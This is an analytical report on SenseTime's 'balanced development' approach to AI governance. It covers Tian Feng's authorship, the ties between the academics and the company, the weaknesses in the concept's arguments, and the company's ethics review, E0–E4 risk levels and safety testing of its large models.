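# Tian Feng and SenseTime's "balanced development" approach to AI governance

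## Who is Tian Feng, and what did SenseTime publish?

SenseTime, a Chinese artificial intelligence company, has called its outlook on AI ethics "balanced development" (平衡发展) since 2021. Broadly, the term means that AI governance and AI development should advance together. SenseTime set out the idea in a series of public reports. Tian Feng (田丰), who headed the company's in-house think tank, the Intelligent Industry Research Institute (商汤智能产业研究院, "the institute"), is the one author common to all of them. SenseTime was selling face recognition and city-management systems when the series began, and large language and image models by 2023, so it had money at stake in how strictly governments would regulate both.

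### The company and its products

SenseTime grew out of the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK), where its founder, Tang Xiao'ou, was a professor of information engineering. A CUHK conference programme described the firm as "focused on computer vision and deep learning", meaning software that learns from large numbers of examples to recognise what is in an image. Xu Li, the chief executive, earned a doctorate at CUHK in 2010, according to SenseTime's *Corporate Governance* page.

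SenseTime's *AI 可持续发展白皮书* (2020), a white paper on "sustainable" AI and the forerunner of the later reports, also lists products the company sold at the time. Face-recognition gates let several hundred thousand people across Sichuan province into their housing compounds without a card. At Beijing's Daxing airport, 58 checking systems matched each passenger's face to a ticket and an identity document. Cameras monitored restaurant kitchens for hygiene violations and bus drivers in Shanghai for yawning and phone calls. An "AI City OS" was meant to link such systems across streets, campuses, banks and metro stations. A year later the company added the Chengdu metro, where passengers who opt in can pay at the gate with their face. SenseTime's *平衡发展的 AI 伦理观* (2021) ("AI Ethics for Balanced Development") puts the whole transaction at under 200 milliseconds. All these figures are the company's own.

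SenseTime sorted this business into four lines: Smart Business, Smart City, Smart Life and Smart Auto. By the company's count, the Smart City line served 162 cities at the end of 2022. In its results for 2023, SenseTime (2024) reported that the line made up about 30% of 2022 revenue. The company said in the 2020 white paper that it aimed for a city that is convenient, efficient, safe and warm. *SenseTimes loss widens 6pc to 64b yuan*, an article in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, describes the smart-city projects more bluntly, as ones that use the company's surveillance technology.

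SenseTime's business then changed quickly. On 10 April 2023 it launched SenseNova (日日新), a family of large models that included a Chinese-language chatbot, an image generator and a tool for making videos of artificial presenters. The same year, SenseTime regrouped its accounts, putting the non-generative parts of its older lines under the label "Traditional AI". The Standard reported that this category fell from 81.9% of revenue in 2022 to 53.9% in 2023. Generative AI rose from 10.4% to 34.8%, according to SenseTime's 2023 annual report. The mix changed more because traditional AI sales shrank, by roughly 1.3 billion yuan, than because generative AI sales grew, by roughly 0.8 billion. Total revenue therefore fell by about 11%, to 3.4 billion yuan. SenseTime explained the fall as a deliberate retreat from Smart City, which by then brought in less than a tenth of revenue. A year later SenseTime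 was calling the older business "Computer Vision" and still counted it as core.

In 2021 and 2022, SenseTime wrote about ethics mainly as a seller of systems that recognise faces, bodies and vehicles, and in 2023 as a seller of chatbots and image generators.

### Tian Feng and the institute

The institute studied the AI industry rather than algorithms. SenseTime describes it on the last page of the 2020 white paper as a "knowledge platform" that would draw on the company's data, technology and customer cases, bring in outside experts, and become China's leading think tank on the AI industry. The institute also supplied much of the material for reports that other parts of the company issued. SenseTime's *“平衡发展”的人工智能治理白皮书* (2022) ("AI Governance for Balanced Development") credits the institute for six of its nine figures, including the one that explains the company's scale of ethical risk.

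Tian came to SenseTime from Alibaba Cloud, part of the e-commerce group Alibaba, where he had been founding dean of a similar institute. CUHK's *Mr. Feng TIAN*, a speaker's biography, gives him the same title at SenseTime's institute. It credits him with eleven books, including *New Infrastructure* and *Cloud Strategy*, and lists him as co-director of the Computational Law and AI Ethics Research Center at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. An event page from SingCham Shanghai, the Shanghai chapter of Singapore's chamber of commerce, carries almost the same English text, so the two count as one source, probably supplied by Tian or SenseTime. Both list a visiting professorship at Shanghai Jiao Tong's Qingyuan Research Institute, and the Chinese version on the SingCham page adds several posts, including deputy dean of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute. It describes an industry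 strategist who writes about the digital economy and takes part in research groups for the Ministry of Science and Technology.

He was still dean in July 2023, when he signed the opening letter of SenseTime's *日日新，思无邪* (2023), a white paper on the ethics of large models. (The title joins the Chinese name of SenseNova, "new every day", to a phrase from the *Analects* of Confucius, "no evil in thought".) By early 2026 he was dean of a different institute, 快思慢想研究院 (roughly, the "Thinking Fast and Slow" institute), and in that role he answered a company's questions about AI trends in *马斯克未来启示,“十五五”AI新趋势与新动能*. He therefore left SenseTime between those two dates, but no more exact date has been found.

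### Four documents, and who wrote them

| Document | Date | Issued by | Authors | Outside names and partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 white paper | 2020 | SenseTime, through the institute | Tian Feng and Liu Zhiyi (the institute), apparently with Lü Baoliang | Lü Baoliang (Qingyuan Research Institute, Shanghai Jiao Tong); Wang Xiaohong (Communication University of China) |
| 2021 report | November 2021 | SenseTime | Tian Feng, Liu Zhiyi, Yang Yan and Mao Xiangming (the institute); Lü Baoliang; James Ong | Qingyuan Research Institute; Artificial Intelligence International Institute (AIII); Xue Lan and Ji Weidong, apparently as advisers |
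| 2022 white paper | September 2022 | SenseTime's AI Ethics and Governance Committee | Hu Zhengkun and Tian Feng | Xue Lan (Tsinghua) and Ji Weidong (Shanghai Jiao Tong), on the editorial board |
| 2023 white paper | July 2023 | The institute and the Shanghai Jiao Tong centre jointly, as the committee's annual report | Hu Zhengkun and Tian Feng | The Shanghai Jiao Tong centre; Xue Lan and Ji Weidong, on the editorial board |

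The institute produced the first two documents, with academics among the contributors. From 2022, SenseTime's ethics committee was responsible for the reports. The committee, set up in January 2020, had four members from the company and two from outside. The address for comments also changed, from a research mailbox to the committee's own. Both authors were now SenseTime employees. Hu Zhengkun directed the company's research on AI ethics and governance, and Tian still ran the institute. The academics had moved to an editorial board, which in 2022 consisted of Xue, Ji and eight SenseTime executives, including Xu Li.

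Tian is an author of every piece in the series, but SenseTime does not say who wrote which parts, and the 2023 letter is the only piece he signed alone. The 2022 white paper quotes Xu Li on why governance and development should run in parallel. It is therefore safer to treat "balanced development" as a company position that Tian helped to write than as his personal theory.

Outside the series, SenseTime's *商汤科技AI伦理与治理前沿实践*, a November 2022 report on the company's practice, presents the founding of the ethics committee partly as a response to state policy. SenseTime kept using the phrase "balanced development" after Tian's time as dean, and its *伦理宣传手册*, an ethics brochure from December 2025, gives the phrase its own heading as the company's ethical outlook.

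### The forerunner of 2020

The 2020 white paper has no theory of balance. The words 平衡发展 occur in it in passing, in a sentence about coordinating regions, town and country, and economic growth with the environment. Its organising idea is the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, the seventeen targets for 2030 that run from ending poverty to protecting the oceans. SenseTime proposed four principles for "sustainable AI" and assigned a set of goals to each:

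- an ethics principle, on obeying local law, respecting local culture and using AI with good intent (gender equality, decent work, reduced inequality, peace and justice)
- a public-benefit principle, on using AI for welfare and spreading knowledge of it (poverty, hunger, health, education)
- an industry principle, which is mostly about consent, data security and collecting as little data as possible (water, cities, consumption, climate)
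- a trustworthiness principle, on open research, intellectual property and the detection of faked media (energy, industry, life in water, life on land, partnerships)

The scheme's weakness is that it includes all seventeen goals. SenseTime does not explain how rules on personal data help to supply clean water, or how detecting deepfakes protects fish, and the connections are hard to see. The goals serve here as a vocabulary that governments and international bodies already accept. The more concrete commitments follow the governance principles that a Chinese national expert committee had issued under the title "Developing Responsible AI". Under each of the eight headings, from "harmony and friendliness" to "agile governance", SenseTime names something it was doing. Some entries are specific, such as its leadership of the national working group on face-recognition standards, but others are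 little more than a statement that the company has strict rules.

The white paper was also, according to its subtitle, a proposal for an industry alliance named AI Shared Future, in which companies, universities and other non-governmental bodies would follow common principles of self-discipline. SenseTime made a largely commercial case to prospective members. It said joining would help them spot business opportunities, cut operating costs and keep up with policy, since firms that fell behind would run more risk. The founding members were to be announced later. SenseTime's reports of 2021 to 2023 do not mention the alliance again. They instead describe Tech4SDG, an Asian alliance on technology for the same UN goals, which SenseTime started with partners and which had more than 40 member institutions by September 2022.

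According to the 2021 report, a UN guide to AI strategies from June 2021 listed the paper among its main reference publications from the private sector. SenseTime cited the listing again in 2022 and 2023 as outside recognition. The listing shows that the guide's compilers thought the paper worth knowing about, but not that anyone at the UN had checked whether the company did what it described.

### How independent were the academics?

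These reports get much of their authority from the universities named in them, most of which already had a tie to SenseTime. The company disclosed many of these ties itself, though in scattered places.

SenseTime's closest link is with Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Xu Li holds two degrees from the university and has been an adjunct professor there since 2018. SenseTime and the university jointly founded the centre on computational law and AI ethics, and Tian became its co-director. He also headed the institute, which issued the 2023 white paper jointly with the centre. In the 2021 report, SenseTime listed ten joint research projects with universities and think tanks. Seven were with Shanghai Jiao Tong, including five at the centre on subjects such as big-data evidence in criminal trials and the legal status of data. Lü Baoliang's Qingyuan institute had also worked with SenseTime, on medical-imaging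 neural networks whose results doctors can interpret.

James Ong, the co-author from AIII, was more a fellow campaigner than a reviewer. He founded AIII, a think tank, to promote "sustainable AI for humanity", and co-founded the Tech4SDG alliance. Biographies from SingCham Shanghai list Tian as the alliance's secretary-general and Ong as its secretary-general for Singapore.

Xue Lan is the most prominent case. He is a professor of public policy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and since March 2019 he has chaired the national expert committee on AI governance, which produced the principles that SenseTime worked through in 2020. He also heads Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance, in which SenseTime holds a vice-chair membership. Two of the ten joint projects were with Tsinghua, including a report on corporate social responsibility built around SenseTime's own theme of "sustainable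 AI". The 2021 report, dated November, ends with a quotation from Xue welcoming SenseTime's efforts on governance. On 7 December 2021, SenseTime appointed him to its board as an independent non-executive director.

He was therefore a SenseTime director when he sat on the editorial boards of the 2022 and 2023 white papers, where the company listed only his Tsinghua post. He is still on the board, and SenseTime's *Annual Report 2025* lists him as chair of both the nomination committee and the corporate governance committee. Webb-site's database entry on the company, *SenseTime Group Inc. 商湯集團股份有限公司*, puts his pay for 2024 at 1.278 million yuan, the same as two other non-executive directors received, so it looks like a standard fee rather than a reward for work on ethics. Nothing here suggests that he acted improperly, and an independent director's job is to question management. But he has been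 a paid board member since December 2021, so his name on a SenseTime report from then on cannot count as an outside endorsement. Ji Weidong, the other academic on the editorial boards, is not a director, and his visible connection is through Shanghai Jiao Tong, where he heads an institute on law and society.

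## What does "balanced development" mean, and does the argument hold?

SenseTime changed the meaning of "balanced development" twice in two years. In 2021 the phrase referred to balance among civilisations. In 2022 it meant governing AI while developing it, and in 2023 it meant keeping both AI and its regulation from racing out of control. Only the 2022 version has a proper definition. The arguments behind it are reasonable, but they don't show whether growth or caution should take priority when the two conflict.

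### 2021: a balance among civilisations

In the 2021 report, SenseTime started from Samuel Huntington, the American political scientist who divided the world into eight civilisations and expected them to clash. SenseTime kept the map and dropped the clash. Heatwaves, floods and the pandemic threatened all eight, it argued, so developing together had become a universal value. An AI ethics that made room for every civilisation's history would therefore serve humanity best, and countries would still set their own standards to suit local conditions. (When SenseTime lists the civilisations a second time, Africa is missing.)

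To find common ground, the company gathered AI ethics policies and standards from around the world and sorted them under three headings, which became its three principles. It then drew a chart with more dots for the countries and organisations that had published more on each theme. This is weak evidence of agreement, because counting documents mostly shows who publishes a lot. The headings are also so broad that almost anything fits under them. "Sustainable development" alone covers the environment, peace, open collaboration and flexible regulation.

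Development came first among the three principles. SenseTime's heading for it was "the right to development is the greatest social responsibility", to which the table of contents adds "and human right". In support, SenseTime cited China's success in lifting 850 million people out of poverty and a UN Declaration on the Right to Development, which it said the Human Rights Council had issued in 2019.

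SenseTime got both the date and the body wrong. The UN General Assembly adopted the declaration in December 1986, some twenty years before the Human Rights Council existed. The council did pass resolutions on development in 2019, so SenseTime may have confused them with the declaration. The error barely weakens the argument, since a declaration by the whole Assembly is better support than a council resolution. The bigger problem is that the declaration's preamble rules out using some human rights to justify denying others, so it can't support ranking development above, say, privacy. The declaration also gives the main duty to states, and SenseTime itself added the step from there to an AI company's social responsibility.

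### The three principles

SenseTime kept the same three principles in 2022 but defined them more tightly.

| Principle | In the 2021 report | In the 2022 white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainable development (可持续发展) | Lasting growth of industry, society and the environment, as a company's foremost social responsibility | Sustainable development of society, the economy, culture and the environment, with open cooperation and new ways of governing AI |
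| Human-centred (以人为本) | Help for poor and vulnerable people, basic rights, respect between cultures | Respect for differences between countries, protection of human rights and personal information, use of technology without bias |
| Controllable technology (技术可控) | Full human control, legal compliance and data security, plus independence in core technology | AI that humans develop, that serves humans and stays under their control, with the controllers responsible for the results |

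The third principle changed most. In its 2021 report, SenseTime first presents it as human control. It argues that AI is a tool with no will of its own, so the people who build, use and regulate it bear the moral responsibility. In a later chapter, SenseTime adds that "controllable" refers even more to 自主可控, independent control over core technology, and gives its work on Chinese chips as an example. It had founded a computing alliance with Huawei, the chipmaker Cambricon and others in July 2021. It had also largely adapted its software to chips from Cambricon and Hygon, was starting to buy them in volume, and was testing chips from Huawei and two smaller firms.

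These are sensible measures for securing supplies, especially for a company that had faced US export restrictions since October 2019, but they have little to do with human control. A Chinese chip doesn't make it easier for an operator to overrule a face-recognition system, and SenseTime never explains how the two meanings fit together. By 2022 it had dropped independence from the definition.

### 2022: the engine and the steering wheel

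In its 2022 white paper, SenseTime defined "balanced development" as coordinating the advance of AI governance and AI development. The paper compares the two to a car's steering wheel and engine, each useless without the other. Governance was to promote the healthy growth of the AI industry and the digital transformation of the economy and society. SenseTime presented this definition as a restatement of its 2021 proposal, although the proposal's reference to civilisations remained only as respect for national differences under the human-centred principle.

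The definition is less balanced than the car comparison suggests. Development is both one of the two things to advance and the purpose of the other, governance. Governance that exists to help an industry grow is a weak counterweight to that industry. The comparison has a similar gap, since a steering wheel changes a car's direction but doesn't stop it. Chinese state media use a similar image in Xinhua's *恪守向上向善 AI产业方能行稳致远* (2026), a commentary on new rules for humanlike AI companions that calls safety a seat belt rather than a brake pad. The procedure SenseTime describes is stricter than its slogan, because it lets reviewers reject a proposed product, halt a project or withdraw something already on sale.

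### 2023: "dynamic balance" and the reply to the pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The letter warned that the leading laboratories were caught in an out-of-control race. SenseTime launched its SenseNova models the following month, and in July it titled the last chapter of its white paper "avoid falling into a 'runaway race'".

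SenseTime welcomed in principle the steps that others were taking or planning, but it disagreed with the letter about the history. It wrote that AI had seen two broadly healthy races over ten years, one in technical methods and one in ways of governing them, and that each technical breakthrough had sped up governance. Its example was AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. By that October, there was a draft European report on civil-law rules for robots, a partnership of American technology companies on AI principles, and a White House report. SenseTime therefore asked everyone to keep a "dynamic balance" (动态平衡), in which neither technology nor the governance of its risks would get out of control.

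The AlphaGo example doesn't support SenseTime's argument. The European Parliament had started work on its robot rules in 2015, before the match. Even if governance did speed up after each breakthrough, it might not have kept pace, which was the concern raised in the letter. SenseTime also gave no example of regulation running out of control. It listed some of the many government initiatives of spring 2023, but most were drafts, hearings and working groups. It also didn't say how to recognise a loss of balance, or who would then have to slow down.

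### How close is this to the government's own formula?

Chinese officials use a similar phrase, "development and security" (发展和安全). The word 安全 covers both safety and security, so the phrase can mean anything from preventing accidents to protecting Communist Party rule. The Center for Strategic Translation's *Uphold the Integration of Development and Security*, an introduction to a 2022 manual for Party officials, traces the idea to Xi Jinping's national security doctrine of 2014. The manual compares the two aims to a pair of wings, or the two wheels of a cart. In October 2020, according to Jie Dalei's *理论视野下的安全与发展* ("Security and Development in Theoretical Perspective"), the Party's Central Committee made coordinating them part of the guiding thinking for the next five-year plan. That December, Xi called for considering national security together with economic and social development in planning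 (*Pursue a Holistic Approach to National Security*, 2023).

The formula entered AI law in July 2023 through the Cyberspace Administration of China's interim rules on generative AI services, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023). Article 3 commits the state to giving development and security equal weight, and to combining the promotion of innovation with governance by law. Kawashima (2025) shows in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, a Japanese study of the rules, that the regulators' April draft was heavily restrictive and that the July text turned sharply towards innovation. SenseTime's 2023 white paper mentions only the April draft.

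SenseTime's wording is close to the official wording. Its 2022 definition uses the same verb, 统筹 (to plan as a whole), that officials use for development and security. The phrase "dynamic balance" was also in circulation. *统筹发展和安全的政治经济学解析* (Chen and Guo, 2023), by two economists at Chinese state institutions, applied it to development and security a few weeks after SenseTime applied it to AI. But SenseTime's white papers mostly pair development with governance. They mention security constantly as a property of data, algorithms and models, but rarely as something to balance against development. SenseTime's pair is closer to the second half of Article 3, on innovation and governance by law.

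The difference matters because security is a goal, while governance is a means of reaching goals. A government that weighs development against security can decide that a profitable technology is too dangerous to allow, but a company that pairs development with governance has only said that there should be rules. The 2021 report is closest to the state's idea where it treats independence in chips as part of "controllable technology", since the Party manual also treats dependence on foreign technology as a danger to the country.

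By 2026 the official formula had spread well beyond the rules on chatbots. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January, has an article on AI that combines support for research with risk monitoring and ethical standards. On 7 September the Supreme People's Court adopted "equal weight to development and security" as a guiding idea for AI cases, according to Zou's *以网络安全法治护航人工智能健康发展* (2026). Version 3.0 of the national AI safety framework followed the same approach that month, according to CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026).

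Xi used the phrase itself in Shanghai in July, according to the Chinese text quoted by Gu (2026) in *读懂人工智能的“千里马之喻”*, a People's Daily article. In the official English version, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), the equal weighting is rendered as "great emphasis on safety and security in AI development". The emphasis may be shifting a little. On 1 December, the People's Daily (2026) described safety and control as increasingly a precondition for high-quality AI development in *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系*. A general AI law still didn't look imminent in March, according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a newsletter's analysis of that month's plan.

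### Too early or too late

SenseTime's chief executive, Xu Li, makes the central argument for balance in a remark printed in SenseTime's 2022 white paper. He says that governing AI too early may hold it back, while governing it too late may have catastrophic results and will cost more.

This is close to the Collingridge dilemma. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge observed that a new technology is easy to change while nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, the technology is so embedded that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge thought the problem with acting early was ignorance, whereas Xu thinks it is lost growth. Collingridge recommended favoring technologies and decisions that people can reverse when they turn out badly. SenseTime's "agile governance" (敏捷治理), meaning rules that change as experience accumulates, takes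 a similar approach. But flexible rules don't help much if the equipment is already widely installed.

The argument also gives no guidance until someone judges how early or late it is. In a 2022 white paper, SenseTime said AI was still at an early stage, but it also reported wide use in city management, education, finance and medicine. SenseTime's own city systems were already widespread. AI in general can be both at an early stage and widely used. But face recognition was largely past its early period, so the warning about acting too late applied more strongly than the warning about acting too soon.

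Chinese policy writers make the same case for the state. Yao (2025), in *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China*, warned that innovation without governance could let risks spiral and that poor governance could stifle innovation. Jiang (2026), in *AI Governance Pursues Balanced Development and Security*, went further and called the balance a common pursuit of all countries, in a comparison that includes American deregulation and the EU's AI Act. If such different policies all count as seeking balance, the word is little guide to what to do.

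### Aspirin and the fixed floor

The 2021 report has a different argument, about how well people need to understand a technology before they use it. SenseTime cited aspirin, which chemists first synthesised in 1897 and which has saved lives on a huge scale, though nobody knew how it worked until 1971. It also cited traditional Chinese medicine and aircraft wings, whose lift Bernoulli's theorem doesn't fully explain. SenseTime concluded that if a technology can rescue people from danger, people should use it promptly, monitor it widely and keep improving it.

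The point about mechanisms is right, since regulators still approve some medicines whose workings are unclear. But they require evidence from trials, and that requirement came after aspirin. The United States began to require proof of safety before sale in 1938, after a liquid antibiotic killed more than a hundred people, and proof of effectiveness in 1962. Aspirin also shows the limits of watching and improving, because doctors had given it to children for decades before researchers linked it, around 1980, to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness. So the analogy supports using AI that nobody fully understands, provided that someone has tested it properly first. SenseTime's rule that products must pass an ethics review before launch is closer to modern drug approval than to the way aspirin was introduced.

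The report comes closest to a rule for hard cases with the phrase "promote development, guarantee the floor" (促进发展、保障底线). This suggests that minimum standards come first and always hold, and that development goes ahead once they are met. That is a coherent position, and much ordinary regulation works this way, but how it would settle a hard case depends on where the floor is set.

In 2021 SenseTime wrote that judging whether an AI application's results are good or bad is "very easy", because universal social ethics provides the test and even people without technical training can apply it. But a few pages earlier it had written that the ethical defaults for approving loans, recommending news and moderating social networks differ from one civilisation to another, and these are exactly the cases where an ethical floor would be needed.

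The later papers partly clarify the term. SenseTime's scale of ethical risk has a prohibited level for products that break the law or its principles, and in 2023 the company asked governments to define minimum requirements. Neither settles what to do about products that are permitted but flawed. Suppose a lawful face-recognition gate works well for most residents and badly for one group. "Balanced development" could justify installing it now and improving it later, or waiting until it works for everyone. In 2022, SenseTime ranked the aims of governance from low to high as usable, reliable, controllable and trustworthy, where "controllable" includes protecting human autonomy and "trustworthy" means in keeping with human values. If products should meet the aims in that order, the ranking favours installing the gate now, but SenseTime may only have meant that the later aims are harder. In 2023,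 SenseTime acknowledged that safety mechanisms can affect a model's performance and called balancing the two a continuing challenge, but it didn't say how much performance it would give up.

The official formula is just as vague by itself. Zou describes coordinating development and security as a process of adjustment with no end point. But the state can attach consequences to it. Under the court's 2026 opinion, generative AI providers are liable if they fail to act in time after someone notifies them that their system's output violates that person's rights, such as privacy or reputation. The amended Cybersecurity Law allows fines of up to 10 million yuan for the most serious security failures. SenseTime's phrase needs similar rules to decide particular conflicts, whether they come from the company or from outside it.

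### What SenseTime asked for

In 2022, SenseTime organised its requests around "three relations" that AI governance had to get right.

On the balance between **ideas and action**, the white paper cited an IBM survey in which more than half of organisations had endorsed common principles of AI ethics but fewer than a quarter had put them into practice. The reasons it gave were that ethics work overlaps with existing departments, there are no agreed standards, and business teams neglect the work when they see no short-term return. This is the most useful passage in the white paper because it concedes that a company's commercial interest can work against governance.

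To balance policy and practice, SenseTime wanted policymakers to provide some leeway for the industry, compatible standards across countries, a larger role for practitioners in making policy, and shared definitions. The case for involving practitioners is fair, since they know what it would take to carry out a rule, but they are also the people the rule would restrain.

SenseTime saw the problem between **technology and users** as one of misunderstanding. It wrote that some users mistake a temporary technical fault for a lasting governance problem, such as when they read a newly installed system's poor recognition as discrimination. It offered no evidence that this happens often. It also cited another IBM finding, that only 40% of consumers trusted companies to develop new technology responsibly. SenseTime took this as a sign that users understand too little about AI governance, but people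 can also have good reasons to distrust companies.

Measured error rates don't support the idea that such faults are mostly early problems that go away as the technology matures. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Identifying a face is a different task, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found gaps there too when it tested 189 algorithms in 2019. Many wrongly matched two different people 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. The problem persisted in tests the British government published in December 2025. At some settings, face-search software that police were already using wrongly flagged Black and Asian people far more often than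 white people.

SenseTime is right that such gaps can shrink. In the 2019 tests, some algorithms from Asian developers showed no large difference between Asian and white faces, probably because of the pictures they were trained on. But a gap in products on sale is a governance problem for as long as it lasts, whatever its technical cause. In the same white paper, SenseTime lists discrimination caused by biased training data as a risk.

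The 2023 white paper ends with four calls, addressed to governments, companies and researchers. SenseTime asked them to:

- define problems accurately and focus on present risks, with clear minimum requirements on privacy, intellectual property, competition and the basic safety of models
- invest more in the tools and research that governance needs
- coordinate regulation between countries, so that there is a common baseline and cross-border compliance costs less
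- build up society's capacity to deal with AI, through public education and through more "guidance and supervision" of the media and public opinion to limit false information

The second call suited SenseTime commercially, since the same white paper introduced SenseTrust, the company's own set of governance tools. Under the fourth call, teaching people how chatbots go wrong helps them judge AI companies for themselves, but supervising public opinion could instead protect those companies from criticism.

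The first call matters most for the idea of balance. SenseTime wanted policymakers to move faster on problems that had already occurred or been observed. That is practical advice for fraud, leaked data and copyright, but it leaves out dangers that nobody has yet seen, which were a large part of what the pause letter was about. It is also hard to reconcile with Xu Li's warning that late governance could be catastrophic, because rules made only after a catastrophe has been observed would come too late to prevent it.

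## How does SenseTime say it applies the idea, and what can outsiders check?

In its 2022 white paper, SenseTime introduced its methods with a short history of AI governance in three stages. The stage of principles began in 2016, when Google, Facebook, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft agreed on principles for AI. Researchers later collected 84 sets of ethical guidelines, 88% of which came out after 2016. The policy stage began in February 2020 with a European Commission white paper that proposed regulating AI according to its risks. By 2022, more than 60 countries had produced over 700 policy initiatives. SenseTime argued that a stage of technical verification began that year. Its examples included AI Verify, a testing toolkit that Singapore's government launched in May, and a Spanish pilot of a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out AI systems under a regulator's supervision.

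SenseTime used "verification" to mean testing in practice whether principles, policies and standards are workable, and using technical tools to check how well each party follows them. The stages overlap more than they do in the scheme, since the EU's AI Act and China's rules for generative AI both came after 2022. But the conclusion is sound, because a principle has little effect if nobody can tell whether a company follows it.

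### "Responsible and verifiable AI"

SenseTime therefore set itself the goal of "responsible and verifiable AI" (负责任且可评估), and said it was the first in the industry to do so. The goal has seven requirements:

- responsibility to people: the system respects their dignity and rights and benefits their health and well-being
- responsibility to society: it respects local customs and helps society develop sustainably
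- responsibility to the environment: its developers consider the effects on nature, and its use benefits the environment
- traceable responsibility: a clearly identified party answers for each module and each stage
- assessed risk: the system passes an ethics review before launch
- an assessable process: logs and documents cover the system's whole life
- assessable results: objective evidence shows that the system meets governance requirements

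SenseTime's English press release uses the word "verifiable", which is stronger than the Chinese term, 可评估. The Chinese term means only that someone, possibly SenseTime itself, can assess the system. The requirements about people, society and the environment are too broad to test. The other four are practical, but a company can meet them all with reviews, logs and files that no outsider sees.

The four levels of governance (usable, reliable, controllable and trustworthy) also differ in how easy they are to test. A usable system performs its task well enough, and a reliable one is secure and robust enough for where it runs. The controllable and trustworthy levels concern human autonomy and human values.

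SenseTime's published tests mostly concern the two lower levels. In 2021 the company reported that its computing platform supported 108 kinds of algorithm, with 87 methods for measuring accuracy and 1,279 test datasets. A year later it described a "model check-up" platform that attacks a model with doctored inputs and looks for hidden backdoors. Engineers can also test part of controllability, such as whether an emergency stop works. There is no comparable test for whether a product fits human values, so a committee judges that.

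### Who reviews a product, and when

The ethics committee answers to the board of directors, according to SenseTime's late 2022 report on its practice. A secretariat, an advisory group and a working group support the committee. Under the rules in the 2021 report, outsiders must hold at least a third of the seats. They cannot hold any other post at the company or have any relationship that could interfere with their judgement.

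Outsiders hold two of the six seats, the minimum, so SenseTime's managers have a majority. *AI Ethics and Governance*, the company's current web page on the subject, adds that either the board or two internal members can nominate an outsider. SenseTime's reports of 2021 to 2023 and its 2025 handbook don't name the two outside members or explain how the committee votes, so nobody outside the company can judge how independent those members are.

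As SenseTime described its ethics review in 2022, the product team can use a set of self-assessment tools to prepare, then submits the product on an online platform. Every AI product has to go through review there three times: as a proposal, before release, and once it is in operation. Reviewers can stop a product at any of these points.

The reviewers use a set of indicators that SenseTime built in 2021. The three principles of balanced development are divided into 11 headings, such as privacy, lack of bias and accountability, and 36 specific indicators. The indicators include whether the training data is representative, whether people gave explicit consent, and whether the system has an emergency stop. SenseTime published the names of the indicators but no pass marks or weights, so an outsider can't use them to repeat a review.

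Separate groups assess privacy and the security of algorithms. Those assessing algorithms consider factors such as the number of users and how far the algorithm intervenes in people's behaviour. In 2021 SenseTime also had a category of "social risk" that included "population replacement" (种群替代) and the "alienation of civilisation". By 2022 it had replaced this with "application management", which covers more immediate problems such as discrimination, misuse and lost jobs.

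### From E0 to E4

SenseTime sorts products into five levels by their effect on personal rights, fair markets, public safety, ecological safety and the safety of the final product.

| Level | SenseTime's label | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | No ethical risk | Contains no machine learning and has no AI function |
| E1 | Low risk | Has no obvious effect on any of the five |
| E2 | Medium risk | Has an indirect or potentially important effect on them |
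| E3 | High risk | Bears directly on them |
| E4 | Prohibited | Goes against SenseTime's ethical principles or breaks the law |

Levels E1 to E3 reflect how closely a product affects people's interests, not how likely it is to harm them, so a well-made product can still be rated E3. This is a reasonable way to decide which products to review most closely. E4 depends instead on what the law and the company's principles forbid. Where no law applies, reviewers have to rely on principles as broad as "human-centred".

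The 2022 white paper's chapter on ethical product design gives a single example, a robot that plays Chinese chess. SenseTime launched the robot on 9 August 2022 as its first AI product for the home. It watches the board through a camera and moves the pieces with a mechanical arm. SenseTime praised it for getting children away from screens and bringing families together, but didn't give its risk level or report what the reviewers had asked about it.

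Under the published criteria, the robot is probably E2, though this is an inference and not SenseTime's own grading. It uses machine learning, which rules out E0. E1 seems too low for a robot with a camera and a moving arm within a child's reach. A few weeks before the launch, a chess robot from another maker had broken a seven-year-old boy's finger at a tournament in Moscow. A strict reviewer might choose E3, since the arm directly affects the product's safety.

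The face-recognition gate on the Chengdu metro is easier to classify. It handles biometric data and takes money from people's accounts, so it bears directly on personal rights and probably falls under E3. That would not stop SenseTime from selling it, but it should bring closer scrutiny.

SenseTime gave the gate's false recognition rate as one in a million but didn't say what it counted, so a reviewer would need more detail to interpret the figure. If the rate applies to each comparison between two faces, a person who never signed up would have roughly a 63% chance of matching someone in a database of a million passengers. If it applies to each trip through a gate, a million trips would produce about one mistake. The second reading is far more plausible for a working payment system, but only the test records could confirm it.

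### What SenseTime added for large models

SenseTime added checks at three points when it launched its SenseNova models in 2023. Before training, staff approve the data sources, and software and people remove faulty, poisoned or sensitive material. After training, testers try to make the model fail. Once the model is in use, filters and human moderators check its inputs and outputs, and labels and hidden watermarks identify the outputs as AI-generated.

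To test the chatbot SenseChat, people scored its answers for qualities such as relevance and readability and counted errors of fact and logic. Testers also reworded questions to see whether the answers stayed consistent, and tried to extract private information from the model. For the image generator, they entered descriptions from the training data to see whether it reproduced the original pictures. The safety tests for both products covered "political sensitivity" as well as "ethical sensitivity". A Chinese chatbot could therefore score well on safety partly by avoiding subjects that the government wants it to avoid, which a user in another country might consider a fault.

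SenseTime reported that its models handled risks well compared with the main competing models, but it gave no scores and didn't name the competitors. It said that, for safety reasons, it would give the results only to selected recipients. It is reasonable to keep the exact prompts that break a model secret, since others could copy them. Publishing overall scores would be much less risky, and without them the public can't check the comparison.

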